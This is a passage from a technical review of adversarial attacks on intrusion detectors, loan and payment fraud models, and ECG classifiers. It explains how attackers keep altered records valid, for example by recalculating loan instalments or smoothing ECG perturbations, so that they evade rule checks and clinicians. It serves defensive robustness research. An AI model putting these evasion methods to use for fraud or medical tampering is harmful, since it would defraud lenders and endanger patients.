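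Suppose the second record is missing, which could easily happen because most DNS traffic uses UDP. One of the surviving rules then requires the protocol to be UDP or the service to be SSH, so it rejects DNS over TCP. The rule set is still sound, because everything it accepts is valid, but it is incomplete, and every DNS connection over TCP causes a false alarm. Sheatsley and colleagues prove more generally that if the list of candidates contains every possible rule, the surviving rules accept exactly the records in the training data, which means the program has memorised the data and learned nothing about other connections.

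They avoid this by limiting the size of the sets. In an example with two features of four values each and four training records, rules with up to three values per set accept only those four records out of the 16 possible ones. Rules with two values per set accept five records, and rules with one value accept seven. Their experiments use one value per set, the most permissive setting, to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. Each rule then lists one value for every feature, and a record must match at least one of those values.

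This makes the rules more general, but they are no longer guaranteed to be sound. For the protocols and services above, the setting leaves six candidate rules, and checking them against the four genuine records removes all six, so SSH over UDP would pass. The rule set in the experiments can therefore accept impossible connections as well as reject genuine ones.

On NSL-KDD, 5,330 of about 10,000 candidate rules survived. Some follow from the protocol or from how the dataset counts bytes. For instance, a refused connection carries no data. But the rules also reflect how attackers happened to probe this network, such as the fact that failed connections to a certain service went to many different destinations. A connection that broke this pattern would still be legal, so to that extent the rule check is an anomaly detector.

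### Islands of valid records

In preliminary experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues enforced the learned rules at every step of an attack, and in some cases the attack could hardly change the input. The valid records formed what they call "archipelagos", small regions separated by invalid ones, whereas the valid images in an unconstrained domain form something more like one large connected region.

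The three services show how such islands form. Suppose an attacker who changes one value at a time wants to get from SSH over TCP to NTP over UDP. He can change the service to DNS, then the protocol to UDP, and then the service to NTP, and the record is valid after each step. Without DNS, he couldn't get there even though the two records differ in only two values, because changing either value first would produce an invalid record, SSH over UDP or NTP over TCP.

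That obstacle limits the search method, but an attacker can change both values at once, as the 2020 attack does with protocol and service. The attacker can also ignore the rules during the search and then repair the result, a step the 2021 paper calls *projection*. For each feature of the altered record, a program counts how many rules its current value satisfies. It frees the 20% of features with the lowest counts (two out of ten or eleven) and keeps the other values unchanged. Then it tries values for the free features, going back whenever it reaches a contradiction, until the record satisfies every rule or no options remain.

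Sheatsley and colleagues tried two attacks. The first was PGD, the standard attack on images, which changes all the features at every step. After more than ten steps, between 60% and 82% of its results broke a rule. The second attack, which they designed for constrained domains, changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its results broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. Projection repaired almost all of the second attack's invalid results.

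The form of the rules helps explain this difference. A record breaks a rule only if it matches none of the values on the rule's list. If the attacker leaves most features unchanged, at least one of them will usually still match a listed value.

### Why the two papers disagree

The two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether constraints make a domain robust, although Ryan Sheatsley is the first author of both. The earlier paper was revised in February 2022, after the later one came out, and the revision still states that network constraints do not appear to add robustness. Comparing the experiments makes the two conclusions easier to reconcile.

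| | Sheatsley and colleagues (2020) | Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Which features occur with which protocol | Learned from combinations of all features |
| Features in NSL-KDD | 41 | 11, without protocol and service |
| Second constrained dataset | UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | Phishing websites, 10 features |
| Attack | Changes few features and resolves conflicts on the way | PGD, repaired afterwards, and an attack that changes few features |
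| Attacker's aim | The label "benign" | Any wrong label |
| Records that still break a rule | The attack avoids them | Count as correctly classified |
| Main result | Success above 95% | Up to 82% break a rule; up to 34% of accuracy restored |

The 2020 and 2021 studies differ most in their rules. The 2020 rules forbid only features that never occur with a given protocol, and TCP, which most connections use, permits nearly all of them. The 2021 rules also forbid certain combinations of values within one protocol. Learning them takes a lot of computation, because the number of candidate rules is the product of the numbers of values that the features can take. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore reduced NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. The reduction removed the protocol and the service, so the learned rules can't include the relation that illustrates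 the method. It also left the attacker far fewer features to change.

Both large figures from 2021 come from PGD. The 82% measures how often PGD, an attack designed for images, breaks rules that were not built into it. The 34% comes from the phishing data and depends partly on how the paper counts failed projections. It treats a record as correctly classified if projection fails, which happened for about 40% of PGD's results on the phishing data. These failures could account for much of the restored accuracy. They don't account for all of the protection, because many of the records that projection did repair were no longer misclassified.

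Counting an invalid record as a failed attack is reasonable, since it could not occur on a real network or would fail a rule check. But projection may change only two features, so its failure doesn't prove that there is no harmful valid record nearby. The second attack found records that followed the rules from the start or needed little repair. An attacker who knows the rules would choose that attack, so its results are a better guide to how much protection the rules provide. Those results also make the two papers look much less contradictory.

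Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, note that robustness tests on tabular data still often count invalid examples as successful attacks. Their testing tool, which they tried on an intrusion detector, gives invalid examples less weight, but only if they are already far from the original record. The tool also checks only the format of each field, such as whether a record has exactly one protocol, so a UDP flow with TCP flags would pass.

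### What a learned rule check would cost

Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that network operators could use rule violations to flag flows that deserve attention. The rules in their attack experiments came from the complete datasets, so none of the original records could break them. To test the rules on new data, they learned a second set from the training records alone. This set was larger, at 5,874 rules, because there were fewer records to contradict candidate rules. Of the 22,544 test records, 401 broke at least one rule, which they report as 1.7%.

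At that rate, the check would raise about 17,000 alerts per million unaltered flows. Axelsson's example had 20 intrusive records in a million. If all 20 were adversarial and the check detected 82% of them, as it might if the attacker used PGD, about 16 of the roughly 17,000 alerts would be real, or one in a thousand. If the attacker used the attack that breaks the rules only 10% of the time, two would be real.

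More than half of the test records are of intrusions, although nobody altered them to deceive a model. Some of the 401 may therefore be alerts an operator would welcome, but the paper doesn't give the number. On the other hand, the test records come from the same data collection as the training records. As services come and go, traffic will change and genuine connections will break more of the old rules.

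The operators could let the program keep learning and delete every rule that a genuine connection breaks. This would reduce false alarms, but each deletion could also let more of an attacker's connections pass the check. Since a single record is enough to delete a rule, the attacker could even remove rules deliberately by sending odd but harmless connections and waiting for the program to learn from them.

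### Recomputing the dependent features

Some rules cause no false alarms because they follow from how the software calculates the record. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, checked eight such rules, including the rule that bytes per second equal total bytes divided by duration. All of the unaltered test flows satisfied them. After ordinary attacks, an average of 74% to 93% of flows broke each rule that involved an altered feature. If an attacker could submit records directly, checking these rules would therefore reject most of the altered records without false alarms.

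Zaro then repeated the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step, so that the relations always held. If the attacker altered packets instead of the record, these features would update automatically. The 2026 attack on language-model classifiers, by contrast, omitted such a relation.

The experiments used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of simulated office traffic and attacks. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mainly the size, number and timing of the packets he sent. The victim's replies and the TCP flags stayed fixed. Each change was limited to ε on a logarithmic scale, so he could roughly double or halve a typical feature at ε = 0.2 and change it by a factor of about five at ε = 0.5.

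Zaro tested four detectors, each with its threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees. The other two are neural networks, a small convolutional network and a transformer. The table gives the share of malicious flows each detected, averaged over five runs. In the second and third columns, the attacker sees the detector's score, raises or lowers one feature at a time, and keeps every change that makes the flow look less suspicious.

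| Detector | Unaltered attacks | Altered, ε = 0.5 | Altered, dependent features recomputed | Attack types absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 18.7% | 20.7% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 66.7% | 65.6% | 22.8% |

Recomputing the features made almost no difference to any of the detectors. The convolutional network missed about four fifths of the altered flows whether or not they satisfied the relations. So these rules expose most of the crude attacks on the record, but they don't prevent an adaptive attack on a weak model. The tree-based detectors withstood both versions for some reason other than the eight relations.

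### Certified detection

A low success rate might only mean that the attack was poor, as it did for many image detectors. With decision trees, it is possible to determine exactly whether any attack could succeed. Each tree compares features with thresholds, so the score is constant within any region where all the comparisons give the same results, and the number of such regions is finite. Zaro therefore used a solver for *mixed-integer programs*, optimisation problems in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. For a given flow, the solver searches for a point that the attacker could reach and that scores below the alarm threshold. If it proves that no such point exists, detection of that flow is *certified*, meaning that no attack on it within the stated limits can evade the detector.

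The limits allow each of the 42 features to change by up to ε from its value in the original flow. Counts must be whole numbers, and every minimum must be below the corresponding mean and every mean below the maximum. At ε = 0.5, certified detection was at least 98.8% for the random forest and at least 99.3% for XGBoost. The solver found 55 real evasions across all the runs and left 49 cases undecided. The proofs cover up to 200 sampled flows per attack type in each run.

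This is much stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks. It shows that the set of successful attacks can be empty for most inputs, at least inside a box. It also makes it harder to generalize from the 2020 paper, whose attacker succeeded on almost every record. That attacker could change the protocol and the service, had no limit on how far a value could move, and faced neural networks that already missed many intrusions.

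Zaro did not expect the trees to do so well, because other researchers have evaded similar models. His untested explanation is that many of the trees' splits depend on the victim's replies and the TCP flags, which the attacker in this experiment could not change. If he is right, the trees may be less robust against an attacker who can change them.

### Outside the box

The assumption that an attacker can't change the replies may fail in a botnet, for example, where infected computers report to a server that the attacker runs. The attacker can then adjust the replies as well as the requests. The certificates don't cover this attacker, because the box of allowed changes holds the replies fixed.

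The box also limits how far each value can move, and nothing on a real network enforces such a limit. Someone who scans a computer for open ports can wait an hour between packets instead of a second, a factor of 3,600. Even moderate changes to some features can push a feature calculated from them outside the box. If the attacker multiplies the bytes by four and divides the duration by four, the bytes per second rise by a factor of 16. The record is still consistent, but that increase may exceed the limit for bytes per second, and then the certificate doesn't cover the record.

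In other respects the box gives the attacker too much freedom, because it contains records that no sequence of packets would produce, including some that break the eight relations. This doesn't weaken the certificates, since a proof that no point in the box evades the detector covers all the possible records in it. But some of the evasions the solver found may not be achievable on a network, and Zaro agrees that generating actual traffic would be a stronger test.

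A more practical way around the certificates is to use a different attack. Zaro removed one type of attack at a time from the training data, retrained the detectors, and tested them on the missing type. The last column of the table gives the averages over six types. XGBoost had a certified detection rate of at least 99.3% inside the box, but it detected only 10% of port scans and 4% of password-guessing attempts when those types were left out of training. The random forest did better, but its results depended heavily on which flows were in the training sample. It detected more than 80% of unfamiliar port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three.

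On a second dataset, the tree-based detectors recognised most unfamiliar attack types and missed mainly port scans and attacks on websites. The average detection rate was 83% for the random forest, 71% for XGBoost and 29% for the convolutional network. How well a detector recognises new attacks therefore varies widely between networks, and its certificates don't predict it.

Zaro tested two anomaly detectors, again with a false alarm rate of 1%. Both missed most attacks, even though the attacks were undisguised and should have stood out to detectors that learn only from benign traffic. One detector, which isolates unusual records with random splits, detected 10.5% of the attacks on average. The other, an autoencoder, detected 4.6%. Both gave most attacks a higher anomaly score than most benign flows. But genuine traffic contains many odd connections, and an attack raises an alarm only if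 it scores higher than 99% of benign flows.

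## Loan and payment records whose fields must agree

A lender's model receives an application as a row of fields, such as the amount, the interest rate, the applicant's income and the number of open credit accounts. Exact formulas relate some of these fields. In *FraudBench*, a set of robustness tests for financial models, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out that a lender can reject an invalid record before the model processes it.

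Dyrmishi and colleagues divide the constraints on such records into three kinds:

- *Mutability constraints* concern the fields that an attacker can't change, or can't change at a reasonable cost, such as a date of birth.
- *Structural constraints* set the permitted values of a single field, such as the loan terms on offer.
- *Inter-feature dependencies* relate several fields. For instance, an applicant can't have more open credit accounts than accounts in total.

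A lender can check permitted values and the relations between fields using the record alone, but it needs a second source for a field's value to detect a change that an attacker should not be able to make.

### An instalment that gives the change away

The monthly instalment *M* of an ordinary loan follows from the amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *n*:

*M* = *L* · *r*(1 + *r*)ⁿ / ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1).

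A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. Suppose an attacker finds that the model would approve the same application for 9,900. If he changes only the amount, a rule check rejects the record because the instalment is still 332.14 but the formula gives 328.82. However, he can use the same formula to calculate the new instalment, without any search, and the record is valid again once he changes both fields.

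Lenders' software normally calculates the instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term, so the four fields agree whatever amount an applicant requests. An ordinary applicant therefore doesn't need to adjust the fields to make them consistent. Checking that they agree is more useful against someone who edits stored records.

A request for 9,900 isn't a lie either, since the applicant will receive that sum. If the smaller loan is safer, approving it may be the right decision. The model makes a mistake only if its estimate of the risk falls much further than the risk itself. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an argument by Kireev and others that this distinction doesn't matter, because the threat is real whenever an attacker achieves his aim with a feasible record, even if the correct label has changed.

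### Facts that the lender can confirm

Recalculating other fields can't hide a false entry when the lender can check it against an outside source. Suppose an applicant pays 800 a month on existing debts but writes 300 on the form, and the lender gets the true figure from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories. Changing other fields won't make the two figures agree, and the applicant can't alter the bureau's figure, just as an attacker can't alter a protected meter in a power grid.

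Confirming the applicant's debts doesn't protect every figure calculated from them. If he earns 2,500 a month, his debts take up 32% of his income. If he claims to earn 4,000, the ratio falls to 20%, and the income, the debts and the ratio still agree. The lender has to confirm the income too, for example with the employer. Otherwise it depends on someone noticing that 4,000 is a lot for the applicant's job. Only 11 of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed considered whether an altered record would look plausible to a person checking it.

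### How an attack keeps a record valid

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, combined several ways of keeping a record valid while changing the model's decision. The first is a penalty for each violated rule. If the rule is that open accounts must not exceed total accounts, the penalty is zero for a valid record and otherwise equals the excess. The attack then increases

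ℓ(*h*(*x*), *y*) − Σ penalty(*x*, ωᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error of the model *h* on a record *x* with correct label *y*, and the sum runs over all rules ωᵢ. An earlier attack called CPGD relied on such penalties. They work poorly for exact formulas, because a search that moves in steps may bring the instalment close to 328.82 without ever reaching it.

The new gradient attack, CAPGD, therefore repairs the record after each step by recalculating every field that a formula defines. It also runs once from the original record and once from a random nearby point, and halves its step size when progress stalls.

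When valid records are too scattered for gradient-based attacks, an attacker can use MOEVA, a genetic algorithm. It combines and mutates a population of altered records, then keeps those that do best on three aims: a wrong label, a small change and few constraint violations. MOEVA needs only the model's outputs, but in these tests it generated 100 new records in each of 100 rounds, or about 10,000 queries for one application. Because it needs so many queries, a real applicant would have to run it on a substitute model.

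CAA, the combined attack, runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed.

### Results on real loans

Simonetto and colleagues tested the attacks on 1.2 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. The models predict whether a borrower will repay. The attacker could not change the 19 fields that the lender controls and had to satisfy ten relations between fields, seven of them non-linear. The table gives the percentage of unrepaid loans that each of five neural networks still flagged under attack, with changes limited to an L2 distance of 0.5. An invalid record counts as a failed attack.

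| Model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD without repair | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 38.3 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 5.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 30.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Anyone who had tested these models with CPGD alone would have concluded that the rules made them perfectly robust. Repairing the record at each step made a clear difference on the loan data, but almost none on two other datasets, of phishing addresses and intensive-care patients. Most of the rules in those two datasets are inequalities or conditions, which leave little to recalculate. An attacker can satisfy the exact formulas in the loan data by arithmetic, even though they look like the strictest rules.

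On a fourth dataset, botnet traffic with 360 rules, CAPGD failed completely against all five models. MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero, and with ten times as many rounds it also reduced the accuracy of RLN and VIME to zero. The other two models' accuracy stayed at about 95%. So three of the five models were vulnerable even though the gradient attack had failed against them.

STG was also fairly robust on the loan data, although its figure fell to 38.5% when the limit was doubled. STG may depend more than the others on fields the attacker can't change, but the experiments don't establish this.

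Training on adversarial records greatly improved some models. Against CAA, RLN went from flagging none of the unrepaid loans to flagging 63%, and TabTransformer improved by 62 percentage points, but VIME reached only 10.4%. The same training badly degraded STG and TabNet, which afterwards flagged only 15.6% and 0% of the unrepaid loans even without an attack. These figures cover only unrepaid loans, so they don't show how often the retrained models would wrongly flag loans that were repaid.

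### One change for every applicant

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* also uses penalties, but it keeps increasing a rule's weight while the altered record violates that rule. On Lending Club data, with an L2 limit of 0.4, this white-box attack succeeded on 45.2% of records, compared with 19.4% for MOEVA and none for ordinary PGD. With more rounds and a population ten times as large, MOEVA overtook it, 69.4% to 56.6%, so the ranking depends on how much computation each attack gets.

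The paper also reports results for a *universal perturbation*, a single fixed change added to every record. It succeeded on 58.3% of records from an office network, 75.4% from medical devices and 49.6% from the SWaT water plant, but on only 2.9% of loans. The instalment formula probably explains much of the difference. In the linear model of a power grid, the same change *Hc* stays hidden whatever the current readings are, whereas in a loan record the change needed to make the fields agree again depends on the other fields. Reducing the amount by 100 at 12% a year reduces the instalment by 3.32 if the loan runs for 36 months and by 2.22 if it runs for 60, so no fixed pair of changes fits both loans. This stops an attacker who makes the same changes to every application, but not one who recalculates the instalment each time.

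The loan figure for universal perturbations also has little to do with fraud. The test altered applications that the model had correctly approved, and succeeded when the model rejected them. A dishonest applicant wants a bad application approved, and would hardly need an attack for that, because this model already approved about 93% of the loans it should have rejected.

### The same model under different tests

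Zeng and colleagues examined how far such conclusions depend on the test. They attacked the same neural networks in four ways, moving each standardised value by at most 0.1. The first attack ignored the rules. The second added a filter that discarded invalid records afterwards. The third repaired the record after each step, using the instalment formula for loans. The fourth also froze the fields that an attacker can't change, such as credit-bureau records and the platform's internal scores.

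The table shows how many altered records changed the model's decision and satisfied every rule, averaged over three runs. The first two versions share a column because filtering doesn't change the number of valid records.

| Dataset | Rules ignored or filtered afterwards | Repair after each step | Repair and frozen fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
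| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, an attacker who takes the rules into account gets valid records past the model for about 11% of the roughly 26,800 loans in the test set. That is more than 700 times as many as remain when attacks that ignore the rules are filtered with a rule check.

Freezing the bureau's fields helped this attacker because it kept him from breaking rules by accident. The published rates imply that he changed about 2,830 decisions with or without the freeze. Without it, about a quarter of the altered records broke some rule, presumably one that the repair step didn't cover, such as the limit on open accounts.

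Freezing fields removed almost all the successful attacks on the online payment records. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the model's reliance on fields the attacker can't control.

The payment figures may understate the danger because the simulated attacker can never change the card type, while a real attacker could use a different kind of card. The model stores the card type as several columns, with a 1 for the correct type and a 0 for the others. The repair step sets the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0. Since no value may move by more than 0.1, this step always restores the original type.

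Filtering also distorts scores that summarise a model's performance. Zeng and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. For the online payments, this area was 0.433 without an attack and 0.075 with one. It returned to 0.433 after filtering, but no altered record had passed the filter, so the restored score measures only how the model handles unaltered payments.

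Filtering can change which model a bank would choose. Under a black-box attack on the same payments, the neural network scored best and XGBoost worst, but filtering reversed the order. Zeng and colleagues did not run the versions with repair against XGBoost, so neither ranking shows which model would better withstand an attacker who follows the rules. This gap matters because many lenders use tree-based models, which Zaro's certificates suggest can be much harder to evade.

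They also tested a simple form of input validation, which pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It made no difference on the loans, which is unsurprising since the attacker moves values by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Adversarial training raised the score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the undefended model's 0.308 on unaltered loans. But the undefended model was weak even without an attack, since a fifth of the loans were bad and ranking them at random would score about 0.20.

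### Reading a published success rate

Of the 53 studies in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 38 enforced permitted values, 33 considered which fields an attacker can change, and 28 dealt with relations between fields. Only 13 did all three. Some of the 28 relied only on a generative model to preserve the relations, although the review cites a finding that up to 99% of the records such models generate can break the rules.

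A success rate that ignores relations between fields can make the model look too vulnerable, because most of the successes it counts may be records that a lender would reject automatically. If researchers only filter out those records, the model can look far too safe. Ignoring limits on which fields an attacker can change would have exaggerated the danger about twentyfold on the online payments and understated it on the loans. No standard correction would make the older figures comparable, so researchers have to repeat the attack with the rules built in.

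Each success rate applies only to one model under one attack. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, CAA succeeded on 19% of the unrepaid loans that STG had correctly flagged and on all of those that RLN had correctly flagged. These rates also count every loan equally, whether the borrower owes 1,000 or 30,000. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, only one of the 53 studies measured success by how much money the bank lost.

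## Electrocardiograms that a cardiologist can inspect

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a curve of the heart's voltage over time, recorded through electrodes on the skin. In the previous cases a program checked the input. Here a cardiologist can inspect the curve for signs of tampering and can also compare their own diagnosis with the model's output. This comparison may reveal tampering even when the altered curve looks genuine, if the curve plainly shows a healthy heart and the model reports a sick one.

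### What a heartbeat looks like

A healthy beat starts with a low bump, the P wave, when the heart's upper chambers (the atria) activate. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike, follows when the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate. The T wave, a broader bump, appears as the ventricles recover. The electrical signal takes much the same path through the heart at every beat, so the waves keep their order and rough shape. Diseases change the curve in characteristic ways. In atrial fibrillation, the atria fire too fast and without coordination, so the P waves disappear and the spikes come at irregular intervals. In some heart attacks, the ST segment, between the spike and the T wave, rises.

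Few of these regularities are strict. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) explains that simple rule-based programs often fail because ECGs differ between patients and change over time in the same patient. Genuine traces also contain noise from muscles and loose electrodes. A cardiologist therefore relies more on noticing what looks unusual than on checking fixed rules.

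The standard hospital recording follows some exact rules. It consists of 12 curves, or *leads*, from ten electrodes. Lead I is the voltage between the left and right arms, lead II between the left leg and the right arm, and lead III between the left leg and the left arm. Lead III must therefore equal lead II minus lead I at every moment. A program can check this, but an attacker can recalculate lead III to match. Single-lead recordings, such as those from watches, have no relation between leads to check.

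### Jagged and smooth perturbations

A small change that would be hard to see in a photograph's brightness shows up as a step in an electrocardiogram's curve. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) found that an attack limited only by L2 distance left rows of small peaks that are "almost impossible in cardiac rhythms". PGD, the standard image attack, produces square steps.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, built an attack without such steps. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. They attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a public competition in 2017. The competition's dataset has 8,528 single-lead recordings, each 9 to about 60 seconds long and labelled as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm or noise. They trained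 the network on 90% of the recordings, and it classified 88% of the rest correctly.

Their attack adds a smoothed version of a perturbation θ to the trace:

*x*′ = *x* + (1/5) · Σ (θ ⊛ *K*ᵢ),

where ⊛ stands for a moving weighted average and the five kernels *K*ᵢ set its width and weights. The widths range from 5 to 19 values, or up to about 63 milliseconds at this dataset's 300 values per second. Suppose an average covers five neighbouring values with equal weights. If θ alternates between +10 and −10, the averages are only +2 and −2, and most of the change disappears. If θ stays at +10 for a while, so does the average. The attack runs PGD on θ and measures the effect on the network after the smoothing, so it favours slow changes that survive.

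With θ limited to 10 microvolts, about a hundredth of the height of a typical spike, the attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test traces that the network had classified correctly. The altered traces also weren't rare points that the network would classify correctly again after a little added noise. Han and colleagues made 1,000 versions of one altered trace by adding fresh noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them.

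All this assumes that the attacker can edit the recording. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reported that the researchers thought it would be hard to do the same with data from a real device such as a smartphone. An attacker who instead sends an interfering signal into the electrodes doesn't know when the recording will start, and the machine filters out some frequencies. Chen, Huang and colleagues simulated an attack under both constraints and still succeeded more than 99% of the time, but had no equipment for a physical test. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) addressed these physical constraints and noted that earlier ECG attacks had been limited to software simulations.

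### What the clinicians noticed

Han and colleagues showed two clinicians 100 pairs of traces, each an original and its altered version, and asked which was which. The clinicians were right 95% of the time on average with the crude attack and 62% with the smoothed attack, where guessing would give 50%. If a clinician recognises a share *d* of the altered traces and guesses the rest, the success rate is *d* + (1 − *d*)/2, so *d* was 90% for the crude attack and 24% for the smoothed one. Even the 24% is probably optimistic, since a clinician at work has no original for comparison. The test also doesn't measure the false alarm rate, because every pair contained an altered trace.

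The clinicians did much better at diagnosis. Han and colleagues gave them 250 pairs of traces and asked whether both traces in each pair belonged to the same diagnostic class. They said yes for 246.5 pairs on average, so the alteration changed their reading in only 1.4% of cases. Medical Xpress concluded that clinicians "were not as easily fooled", which is right about the diagnosis, but they mostly failed to recognise the tampering.

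Chen, Huang and colleagues found the same with three cardiologists, who diagnosed 12 original traces and 36 altered ones in random order. Every cardiologist gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. A third of the altered traces came from the crude attack, but the cardiologists attributed the irregularities to instrument noise. They judged the rhythm mainly by the intervals between peaks, while most of the perturbation was in the valleys. So cardiologists who are used to noisy traces may not be suspicious of even a visible alteration.

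A cruder way to cheat is to submit another person's ECG. The trace is genuine, so inspecting it would not expose the swap. However, Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that ECGs are nearly as individual as fingerprints, and a system could compare the trace with the patient's earlier recordings. An ECG altered by the small perturbations would pass that comparison because they leave the individual features intact.

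### Attacks that imitate a disease

Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, tried to deceive the cardiologist as well as the model. They computed a single perturbation for all patients, kept it smooth and below 15 hertz, and limited it to 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts depending on the lead. It succeeded 82% of the time against the network it was built for, and 58% and 31% of the time against two networks of other types. In about 90% of the successful attacks, the resulting diagnosis was a heart attack, which Jia and Liao attribute to a false rise in the ST segment.

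They state that cardiologists found such changes plausible, but don't say how many took part or how often the changes deceived them. One reason to doubt the claim is that the same waveform can't follow every patient's heartbeat, so the false rise would often fall in the wrong part of the beat. Also, none of the three limits requires the leads to be consistent with one another, so a program that compares lead III with leads I and II might reject the recording. A more careful attacker could fix both problems, and a cardiologist who then saw a convincing ST elevation would have good reason to agree with the model.

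In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three cardiologists judged whether each of 50 traces was real or generated. They were right 52%, 44% and 44% of the time, no better than guessing. The generated traces came from a network that fills in nine missing leads from the other three, and they weren't designed to cause a wrong diagnosis. The test therefore shows that cardiologists can fail to recognize artificial traces by eye, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed. A program might do better, as one did with the generated grid readings that had too little noise.

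In another test by Guan and colleagues, physicians diagnosed heart attacks from generated traces alone. They found all 26 cases but also reported a heart attack in 16 of the 29 people without one. The physicians may have been deliberately cautious, or the network may have exaggerated abnormal patterns. It's impossible to distinguish these explanations without the physicians' diagnoses from the original recordings.

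### Models and defences since 2020

Newer defences have made the 2019 attack much less effective, but stronger versions still work. Wiedeman and Wang used the same dataset to attack *ensembles*, groups of networks whose outputs they averaged. The table gives the percentage of traces classified correctly under the smoothed attack. At ε = 10, the limit that Han and colleagues used, even the ordinary ensemble's accuracy fell by only about 15 percentage points.

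| Ensemble | No attack | ε = 10 | ε = 50 | ε = 75 | ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8 | 68.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Networks trained to use different features and frequencies | 85.6 | 67.1 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial training | 83.4 | 79.5 | 59.2 | 36.0 | 17.2 |
| Adversarial training and different features | 80.1 | 77.4 | 62.4 | 47.7 | 29.0 |

Larger perturbations may be easier to see, but Wiedeman and Wang did not test whether clinicians could spot them. Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on unaltered traces. On a 12-lead dataset, it reduced the ensemble's accuracy on these traces from 80% to 58%.

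Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification*, combined adversarial training with a network that limits how far a small change in the input can spread. On single heartbeats, its accuracy fell from 92% to 78% under their strongest smoothed attack and to 23% under the strongest crude one. Their 12-lead results probably overstate robustness. With changes of up to 0.01, PGD left the accuracy at 85%, but a related gradient attack with the same limit reduced it to 61%, so PGD had evidently missed many perturbations that work.

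Removing noise from the trace first doesn't stop a smooth perturbation, because it doesn't look like noise. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, compared several defences under the smoothed attack. The attack reduced an undefended network's F1 score from 0.80 to 0.53. Under the same attack, the score was 0.38 with a denoising defence and 0.71 with adversarial training on that type of attack. Such training doesn't necessarily protect against other types of attack. In the SCAR experiments, a network trained only on the disease-like perturbation withstood 3% of ordinary PGD attacks.

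*Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, a review, finds that few cardiovascular studies prove their models are robust or even test them under attack.

### The cost of reading every trace

If a cardiologist reads every trace, the small perturbations do little harm, since they barely change the cardiologist's diagnosis. But then the model saves little work, though it can still put urgent cases first. This may be acceptable for a ten-second hospital recording, but a patient who wears a monitor for a day produces 2,880 half-minute strips, which would take a cardiologist eight hours to read at ten seconds per strip.

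A hospital could check a random sample instead. If it checks 1% of the traces, a single altered trace has a 1% chance of being checked. Someone who alters 300 traces to inflate medical bills has a 95% chance of having at least one checked. Sampling is much more useful against repeated fraud than against an attack on one person. But a wrong diagnosis is weak evidence of fraud, even in a checked trace. A model with 88% accuracy makes about 120 mistakes in 1,000 traces without any attacker, so ten more would be hard to notice.

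The person who reads the trace also has to be someone other than the attacker. Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest that a cardiologist might alter traces to deceive an insurance company's software. The insurer would then need someone of its own to read the trace, or proof that nobody has changed the file since the recording. Han and colleagues recommend systems that certify this from the device onwards.

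If cardiologists check only surprising results to save time, an attacker can avoid review by choosing an unsurprising one. About 60% of the recordings in the 2017 dataset are normal, so a normal label is unsurprising. Although cardiologists who review only abnormal results will catch the error when the model labels a healthy patient as having atrial fibrillation, they will miss a patient with atrial fibrillation whom the model labels as normal. That patient may go untreated and have a stroke.

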